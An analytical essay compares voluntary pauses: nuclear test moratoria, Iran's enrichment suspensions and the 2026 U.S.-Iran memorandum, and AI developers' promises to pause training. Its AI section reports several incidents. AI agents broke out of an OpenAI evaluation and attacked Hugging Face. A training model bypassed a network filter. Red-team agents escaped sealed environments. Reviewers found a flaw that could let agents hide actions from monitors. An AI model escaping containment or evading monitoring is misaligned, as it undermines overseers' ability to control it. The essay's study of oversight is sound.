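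The powers have also kept the means to respond if another country resumes testing. When Clinton supported the treaty, he promised to maintain the ability to resume testing, the kind of readiness that Kennedy had called impossible. Russia runs experiments without announced explosions at Novaya Zemlya, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites reports of renovation at the base there. Ready test sites reduce what a country gains by breaking the pause first, but they also let it resume testing faster.

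Thorn and Westervelt, who worked at Los Alamos, drew a different lesson from the first pause. They argued that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble if it is barred from testing them. They wrote that the laboratory had already tested a safer version of one of its suspect bombs only by luck. Their warning applies most strongly to new designs. Since the 1990s, the American laboratories have certified the stockpile without explosive tests by staying close to designs they had already tested.

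North Korea's record supports this explanation of the pause, because the country had little trade or goodwill left to lose and tested six times between 2006 and 2017. India and Pakistan, which had more to lose, tested in 1998, faced sanctions, and then declared their own halts. Neither has announced a test since.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy does that work and that nobody knew whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile launches. Days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump said that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing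 and that he did not want the United States to be the only country not testing. His order thus made American restraint depend on what the United States judges other countries to be doing in secret.

On 5 November President Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. He was responding to the expectation that the United States might resume testing. That expectation makes waiting less worthwhile, as it did for Khrushchev in 1961. The experts Losey (2025) consulted for *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would follow and would get a chance to catch up.

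In February 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting a small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to muffle it. China denied this. The monitoring organisation said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart, too weak for it to determine their cause from that data alone.

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads, set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The blast was in a large cavity about 300 metres down, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, which added that the United States had still not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*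 (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the allegation against China. Inspectors might be able to settle that allegation at Lop Nor, but the treaty gives them the right to go there only once it is in force, which cannot happen until both China and the United States ratify it.

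## Iran's pauses in uranium enrichment, 2003 to 2026

Iran has promised three times since 2003 to pause or limit uranium enrichment, and outsiders can check whether it is complying only by sending inspectors into its plants. It suspended enrichment for about two years while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, it limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions, but it began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement. In June 2026, after more than three months of war, Iran promised the United States that it would leave its programme unchanged during sixty days of talks.

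Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90. Iran converts uranium concentrate into hexafluoride gas at Isfahan, then spins the gas in centrifuges, mainly at Natanz, to raise the share of uranium-235. A promise to stop enriching might cover only the spinning, or it might also cover making the gas and the centrifuge parts.

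### What "suspension" covered, 2003 to 2005

In September 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, called on Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work. With Iran at risk of referral to the UN Security Council, the British, French and German foreign ministers went to Tehran in October. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment voluntarily, "as defined by the IAEA", according to the text published by the state news agency IRNA (2003). The joint statement set no date, according to Arms Control Today's *With Deadline Looming, European Foreign Ministers Strike Deal*, and Iran did not stop its centrifuges until November.

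The parties then argued for a year about the rest of the work.

| Activity | Iran's list, December 2003 | Iran's pledge, February 2004 | Paris agreement, November 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running centrifuges | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended |
| Making centrifuge parts | Left out | Suspended as far as possible | Suspended |
| Making hexafluoride gas at Isfahan | Left out | Left out, in Iran's view | Suspended |

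The Europeans obtained the February pledge by offering to help Iran clear its record at the IAEA by June. Three private companies kept making centrifuge parts anyway, and Iran blamed contract disputes. In May the inspectors told Iran that the tests it planned at Isfahan were large enough to count as producing feed gas for centrifuges. Iran answered that its suspension had never covered making that gas.

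In June 2004 the IAEA's board criticised Iran's cooperation, and Iran responded by resuming work on centrifuge parts and assembly. Later that summer it began to process about 37 tonnes of uranium concentrate at Isfahan. According to MEMRI, an American institute that translates Middle Eastern media, Iran argued that it had promised only a temporary halt and that Europe had defaulted first. The board regretted that the suspension fell well short of what the agency had understood Iran to have promised, and that Iran had since reversed part of it (IAEA 2004).

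Iran could defend its original list, because enriching uranium means separating its isotopes, and making rotor tubes doesn't do that. Iran was complying narrowly, keeping to the words of its promise and continuing any work they left out. But it had promised to suspend enrichment as the IAEA defined it, so the agency decided what that included. Iran broke the promise when it went ahead with the work at Isfahan after inspectors had said the work was covered. Making parts again in June broke the February pledge however the pledge is read, although Iran announced the decision and invited inspectors to watch. Los Alamos had interpreted the American testing pause just as narrowly in 1959, but in secret, so nobody could object.

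Iran broke no law by ending the suspension. In Paris the Europeans accepted that it was "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation", according to the text on Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. Iran did breach its safeguards agreement with the IAEA by failing to report years of work with nuclear material.

The Paris agreement of November 2004 listed each suspended activity because the vague wording of 2003 had caused so much trouble, as NTI explains. Iran accepted for the first time that making centrifuge parts and the gas fed into centrifuges counted as enrichment-related work (MEED's *Iran buys more time*). It kept its Isfahan plant running until the suspension took effect there on 22 November. Days later it asked to exempt 20 centrifuges, then dropped the request (Los Angeles Times' *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment*).

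With the scope settled, Iran and the Europeans disagreed about how long the suspension should last. Iran would suspend the work "while negotiations proceed" on a long-term arrangement (IAEA). That arrangement was to give Iran guarantees on trade, technology and security, but a European diplomat told Arms Control Today that the Europeans hoped it would also lead Iran to dismantle its plants. The Europeans had little reason to hurry, because the suspension would last as long as the talks did. Iranian officials complained that Europe was turning a temporary halt into a permanent one by prolonging the negotiations.

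On 1 August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that it would restart uranium conversion at Isfahan. Four days later the Europeans delivered their offer, which asked Iran to give up making its own reactor fuel in return for fuel supplies from abroad and security assurances. Iran rejected the offer and resumed conversion on 8 August. The Paris text did not say who would decide whether negotiations were still proceeding, so Iran decided for itself. Iran also had less to gain from waiting, since it had finished equipping Isfahan during the talks, as its chief negotiator, Hassan Rohani, later told an Iranian audience. Iran resumed enrichment at Natanz in early 2006. The Security Council then ordered it to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused.

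### The 2015 deal and its automatic penalty

By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. In July 2015 it concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, which cut the number to about 6,000. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. These limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, which gave the other powers time to respond.

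Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and monitor uranium mines and mills, as well as the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran could therefore no longer build up its stock of centrifuges outside the terms of the pause, as it had in 2004. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the parties could order it to comply by five votes out of eight, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block the order. The whole process would take at most 24 days.

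Most sanctions relief began only in January 2016, after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had removed the centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The other powers wanted protection against a later breach, but once the Security Council lifted the UN sanctions, Russia or China could veto any attempt to bring them back.

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved this with a procedure known as snapback. Any party could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so each of them could restore the sanctions alone. This procedure was due to expire in October 2025.

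In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its allied militias. He did not show that Iran had exceeded the limits, and the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within them. Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) describes this as a withdrawal "despite Iran's compliance". The United States restored its own sanctions within six months, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran, and European firms left. European governments set up a payment channel to get around the penalties, but it carried out only one transaction.

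Snapback could not prevent this because it restored sanctions on Iran and did not penalize the United States for ending relief. Presidents had suspended most American sanctions by signing waivers that they had to keep renewing, so Trump could end the relief without anybody's consent. Iran's only remedy under the deal was to stop performing too. A forfeit, such as a deposit in a neutral bank that Iran would receive if the sanctions returned, might have bound the United States, but nobody could have forced Washington to make the deposit.

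Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps, usually sixty days apart, to press the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and in January 2020 it stopped observing any limit on centrifuges. It presented each step as reversible. These were the small, repeated penalties that Schelling recommended, but they fell on the Europeans, who could not restore American sanctions relief. After 2020 the steps became larger. Iran curtailed inspections in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent that April.

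The inequality in the first section shows why the threat of snapback did not stop Iran. If the American exit cut the value of cooperation from 2 to 0.5 per period, the loss from a breach that was certain to be detected would fall from 18 to 4.5. The return of UN sanctions would add 4, raising the loss to 8.5, still less than the gain of 10 from breaching.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a party. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members answered that it had given up the right by leaving the deal, and other governments ignored its claim that the sanctions were back. The Europeans could have used the procedure at any time but held off for six years after Iran's first breach. Snapback could only restore all the sanctions at once, and using it would have ended whatever remained of the deal.

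In June 2025, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating again, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants and the United States bombed three of them. Enrichment stopped because the plants were wrecked. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to an IAEA report that Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published in Persian translation.

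Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors and entered talks on matters including its enriched uranium. On 9 September Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

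The threat of snapback led Iran to promise inspections, but restoring the sanctions removed that threat. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, and American sanctions had already done most of the damage that the UN's could do. Snapback worked legally as its designers intended, because no veto could stop it, but it did not reopen any plant to inspectors or reduce Iran's stock of uranium.

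### The memorandum of June 2026: who received what, and when

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Two days earlier, according to The Irish Times, Iranian negotiators had offered to dilute their country's highly enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Iran had about 440 kilograms of it, enough for 10 to 15 weapons after further enrichment (Lincy and Caves 2026, in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*). Iran attacked ships and so closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April and then a memorandum, which Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June.

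The text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) spreads the obligations over several dates.

| When | The United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | Stop fighting, start lifting the blockade, allow oil sales | Stop fighting, arrange safe passage for ships, leave the nuclear programme as it is |
| Within 30 days | End the blockade | Restore shipping through the strait |
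| During the talks | Impose no new sanctions, agree how to release frozen funds | Leave the nuclear programme as it is |
| In a final deal, due within 60 days | End all sanctions on an agreed schedule | Dilute the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, accept terms on future enrichment |

Iran received benefits before it had to take any new nuclear steps. It could sell oil legally from 22 June, when the Treasury issued a licence, and it gave up almost nothing by pausing because its main plants had been idle for a year. Lincy and Caves contrast this with the interim agreement that preceded the 2015 deal, under which Iran immediately had to dilute half of its uranium enriched to 20 per cent. They warned that if the 2026 talks failed, the memorandum would have done nothing about the stockpile. The criticism is fair, but the uranium lay in bombed sites, and the two sides would first have had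 to agree on how to reach it.

Iran had reasons to insist on this order. It had carried out its commitments first in 2016 and lost the benefits two years later, and it had come under attack twice during negotiations. Paragraph 13 therefore allowed talks on the final deal to begin only once the fighting had stopped and the United States had begun to lift the blockade, allow oil sales and act on the frozen funds. In 1946 Iran had likewise made the Soviet army leave before the Iranian parliament would vote on an oil concession. American officials, by contrast, stressed the later stage, telling reporters that broad sanctions relief would follow only "to the extent that you perform on the nuclear questions".

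The parties disagreed about when the frozen money was due. In the copy published as NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), the United States promises to make the funds available "upon the implementation of this MoU". Iran Watch's copy has a full stop before those words, so they apply only to talks about procedures. American officials said that Iran had to carry out the terms first, while Iranian officials had hoped to receive the money at signing.

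The difference matters because these funds, which Lincy and Caves put at tens of billions of dollars, were a lump sum that the United States could not easily recover. Oil income arrives week by week, so the threat to cut it off gives Iran a continuing reason to comply, like v in the inequality, whereas money already handed over does not. The June exchange was easy to begin because the two sides could stop most of it at short notice. Washington could cancel the oil licence and restore the blockade, and Iran could attack ships.

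### Who broke it first

Washington can argue that it acted on time and Iran did not. The oil licence came five days after the signing. At the end of June, drones attacked two ships in the strait, and the United States blamed Iran and struck back (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Lincy and Caves write that Iran targeted ships using a route along the Omani coast, outside Iranian waters. The memorandum prohibited force and obliged Iran to use its "best efforts" for safe passage, and it did not mention Iranian permission. The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's elite military force, then attacked three more tankers. On 7 July the United States struck targets in Iran and ended the licence, with payments for oil already on its way going into a blocked account (CBS News, *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*).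 An American official called the memorandum "entirely performance-based".

Iran's case starts with earlier events. The first paragraph of the agreement prohibited threats as well as force, and within days Trump threatened to resume attacks if there was no deal, which Davenport calls an apparent violation. The paragraph also covered both sides' allies and named Lebanon, but Israel said it was not bound and kept its troops there. Iran also maintained that it was managing the strait as agreed, because paragraph 5 tasked it with making the arrangements for ships. It had warned that vessels on routes outside its control could face consequences (Jewish Insider's *U.S. revokes Iran oil sanctions relief after Tehran continues attacks* (2026)). Above all, the United States had promised oil waivers "until the termination of sanctions", without conditions, but withdrew them after fifteen days. A week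 later it reimposed the blockade.

The American case is stronger on the ships, since a duty to arrange safe passage can hardly include firing on vessels that choose another route. But the memorandum does not contain the term "performance-based", so Washington has to rely for the licence on the general principle that a serious breach by one side allows the other to suspend its part. Trump's threat came first, but the two governments kept meeting after it, and neither cited it at the time as a reason to stop performing.

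Nobody could rule on any of this. The memorandum provided for a mechanism to monitor its implementation, and at Lucerne on 21 and 22 June the negotiators agreed to set up working groups on monitoring and disputes. But two weeks later each government acted on its own judgment. They had also begun to disagree about inspections. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had promised to invite inspectors back, and Iran denied it. The published text supports Iran, since it mentions IAEA supervision only for diluting the uranium under the final deal. However, Iran's older safeguards agreement obliges it to admit inspectors whatever the memorandum says.

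### After the sixty days

The sixty days ran out on 17 August without a deal or an extension. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman who said that American violations had made the deadline obsolete and that Iran had "not entered into any negotiations". Delegations had met in Lucerne and Doha to discuss carrying out the memorandum, but in Iran's view the conditions in paragraph 13 for starting the negotiations themselves were never met. Two days after the deadline, Trump announced "Economic Warfare". Davenport concludes that both sides had violated the ceasefire.

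In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, where Russian and Chinese opposition made action unlikely. In October Iran proposed reopening the strait and starting nuclear talks, and called the American reply "inadequate" (Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*). Vice President JD Vance wrote to propose direct talks, but on 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to other work (Arms Control Today's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). By the start of December Iran was reporting that tankers had struck mines in the strait, and American forces were escorting ships through it (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026)). Iran wanted the sanctions and the blockade lifted before it would negotiate, while the United States refused to make concessions just to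 start talks, according to an Axios report relayed by Lebanon24.

Iran may still be keeping its promise to leave its nuclear programme as it was. In September Davenport saw no concerted effort to rebuild, and Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, later said there was no sign of repairs at the damaged plants. But his inspectors have not entered those plants since June 2025. On 13 November the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran keeps much of its enriched uranium. In June 2025 Iran had announced a new enrichment plant in the Isfahan complex. The inspectors were due to see it on the day Israel attacked, and they still do not know what condition it is in.

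At the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had ended monitoring and that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV (2026), *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, has said that no inspector will enter the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and the United States has met Iran's terms (Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper), and Iran would decide whether both conditions had been met.

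## AI developers' promises to pause their own work

Since 2023, several companies that build the most advanced AI models have said they would stop training or releasing a model if it became dangerous before they had the safeguards to contain it. Outsiders mostly see what these companies choose to show them, whereas Iran's enrichment plants are in known places and its safeguards agreement obliges it to admit inspectors. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, twice paused some of its training, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

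Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the most expensive stage, gives the model its basic abilities by having it predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The finished model is a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's controls.

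### A condition about what a model can do

A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describes such promises as if-then commitments. The developer promises to delay release or further development of any model with a specified dangerous capability until specified safeguards are in place. In the primer's example, the capability is giving a malicious person advice that creates a substantial chance of his making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only in a form from which a determined user could not extract the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause earlier, once tests showed that the model was close to having the capability.

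People who disagree about the danger can sign the same promise to pause if a model reaches a dangerous capability. Those who expect such models soon expect safeguards soon, while sceptics expect little more than extra testing. But the condition also makes the promise time inconsistent, because the company gives up almost nothing while the capability is years away, and the losses from stopping come later, when rivals are close and the model is nearly ready to sell.

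The condition is also hard to test. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give a model to people without expertise and see whether they could build a weapon. Researchers can substitute harmless materials, but that is slow and expensive, so most tests consist of chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from dangerous, but one that does well may only have memorised similar questions, or may be even more capable than the testers managed to show. Somebody then has to judge how capable the model is, and the primer suggests adding safeguards before the capability is clearly present, to leave a margin.

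In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to go on sale, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for tests. After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report. The policy delayed a product despite commercial pressure, but Anthropic itself had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the result.

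### What the companies promised

| Text | When the company would stop | What lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | When a model reaches a safety level for which safeguards are not ready | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | When a model reaches a warning threshold before safeguards are ready | Adding "additional protocols" instead of pausing |
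| Seoul commitments, sixteen companies, 2024 | When safeguards cannot keep severe risks below the company's thresholds | Each company defines its own thresholds |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025 | Before release of a "High" model, and during development of a "Critical" one, if safeguards are insufficient | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's rewritten policy, February 2026 | When it lacks adequate safeguards but has a significant lead | The lack of such a lead |

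Anthropic modelled its 2023 safety levels loosely on the ones that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI's original framework, also from 2023, was stricter on paper than its successor. It allowed release only if a model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and further development only if it was "high" or lower. The April 2025 revision introduced the clause that lets OpenAI relax requirements in response to a rival's release. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed and say publicly what it was doing, while keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, if several companies adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their standards.

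At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, the Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France. Under all five texts, the company sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, though it may consult outsiders. Government institutes have tested some models before release, with the developer's agreement. The companies can also amend their own texts. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting a trust that chooses some of the directors, and OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to its text.

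None of the texts sets a penalty for a breach, but California has added one. Since January 2026 its law has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company that finds its promise too burdensome has little reason to break it. The bet made by Schelling's house buyer had the same weakness, because the man holding it could release him from it.

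Anthropic changed its promise in February 2026. Semafor, an American news site, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world would be no safer. Amodei later gave a broader defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling pausing "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible.

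Critics reply that such conditions excuse the company from ever acting. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, calls Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept ...". The same objection applies to the lead condition. Amodei himself says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could nearly always say that its lead was too small. A more sympathetic reading is that the old promise was no longer believable, and that an honest smaller promise is worth more than a large one the company would abandon under pressure. But the smaller promise is worth more only if it still leads the company to act. Anthropic has since delayed work, as described below, though for reasons it chose at the time.

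### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke out of an OpenAI evaluation and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning for its latest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The wording of the pause allowed other training to continue, and OpenAI decided what counted as deployment-focused.

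The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. While working to identify a person mentioned in a blog, a model in training bypassed a faulty filter on its internet connection and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within fifteen minutes, and an employee began to review it three minutes later. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop OpenAI expected did not happen. These details come from *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), an account of the company's reports in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Governments in the earlier cases could usually halt their troops or centrifuges by giving an order, but an AI developer may not fully control the activity it has promised to stop.

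OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning and its own internal use of its most capable models. The restrictions applied to its research systems, which are separate from the ones customers use. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, giving them code and hints. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sealed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It concluded that agents had no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

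OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after eleven days, but did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, outsiders relying on its public statements could have thought that the pause was still in force. OpenAI alone also judged whether the repairs were good enough. Britain had likewise judged whether its own condition for leaving Egypt was met, but it had an interest in finding the condition unmet, since that let the garrison stay. A company that has stopped earning from its research has the opposite interest.

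The outside evidence was mixed. On 22 October METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

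### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Amodei had proposed a remedy for this on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of badly controlled agents might do with greater abilities. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on safety. He uses "pacing" to mean allowing time for safeguards and having outsiders confirm them, while training continues.

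His plan has three steps:

- Each developer admits independent evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, with help from their governments.
- Those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Amodei calls the key to verifying any promise about pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed with the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

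Anthropic's evaluators were in place by 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, but customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, another Reuters report.

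UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* indicates that OpenAI had only promised evaluators at that point, although the pilot review had given METR and Redwood some access. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic became more open during the talks.

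The arrangement meets part of Myerson's test for a neutral observer. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic also asks its evaluators to have no stake in the company, according to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and defined the categories of information that the company may withhold. Reuters cites experts who doubt the independence of evaluators selected in this way.

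Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the scheme. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they will spend most of their time trying to read everything the company produces. He calls the scheme a pilot and would judge it by whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable. Unlike a bank regulator, METR also cannot give orders to the company it examines.

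In an earlier study, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping with the work. METR had interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data supplied from mid-August to late October, a period that included Amodei's call to slow down. Anthropic did not break a promise by speeding up, since it had promised only to admit evaluators. But the public would not have known the figure without METR's access.

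Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates in the report, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that disclosing the causes of the acceleration would show rivals how to go faster. Disclosure and secrecy are in real conflict here, as they are over warhead designs in arms inspections. The most useful evidence about the pace of development is therefore also the evidence a company has the most plausible reason to withhold. METR did this study under separate terms from the embedded team, whose terms might secure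 fuller publication.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that independent evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop". They propose a supervisor outside the company with authority to halt training or deployment, first under a contract and later by law. As a first step, which a company can take alone, they suggest publishing who made each important decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. The challengers' names would stay out of the public record so that junior staff could object without being punished. Companies would also publish how long they take to build a system and to check it. A company could publish all this and still override every objection, but its critics would know who was responsible.

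In the first section's inequality, evaluators raise p, the chance that somebody catches a breach. Their reports matter only if somebody else then withholds something from the company. Amodei relies partly on recruits for this. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this a "cool dynamic" but notes that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that a company trying to lead the field draws its rivals into a faster race, while its own standards remain "woefully inadequate".

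### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest stock-market listing on record. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He said the delay was meant to hold Anthropic to a higher standard and was not caused by any incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, includes his argument that six weeks is substantial because American developers are so close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead.

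Anthropic's pause covered one stage of one model. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other staff were to follow. Anthropic also moved sensitive training to isolated computers and dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its commercial releases continued, and Tech Trenches lists one new model in September and two on 9 November.

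Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, so outsiders could not compare it with the new one. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay, but points out one partial check. In its stock-market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. False statements in such a filing can lead to lawsuits, so the claim has some legal weight that an essay lacks. The filing does not bind Anthropic to make the delay last until January or to use the time productively.

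The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them at the close, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the essay. The reaction doesn't support the fear that listed companies can't afford restraint, at least for six weeks. It also suggests that investors thought the company was giving up little, which makes the pause weaker evidence of what a company would do when it had more to lose. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up much more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, probably a significant part of a lead of several months. That was a delay in release, and the company again chose when it ended.

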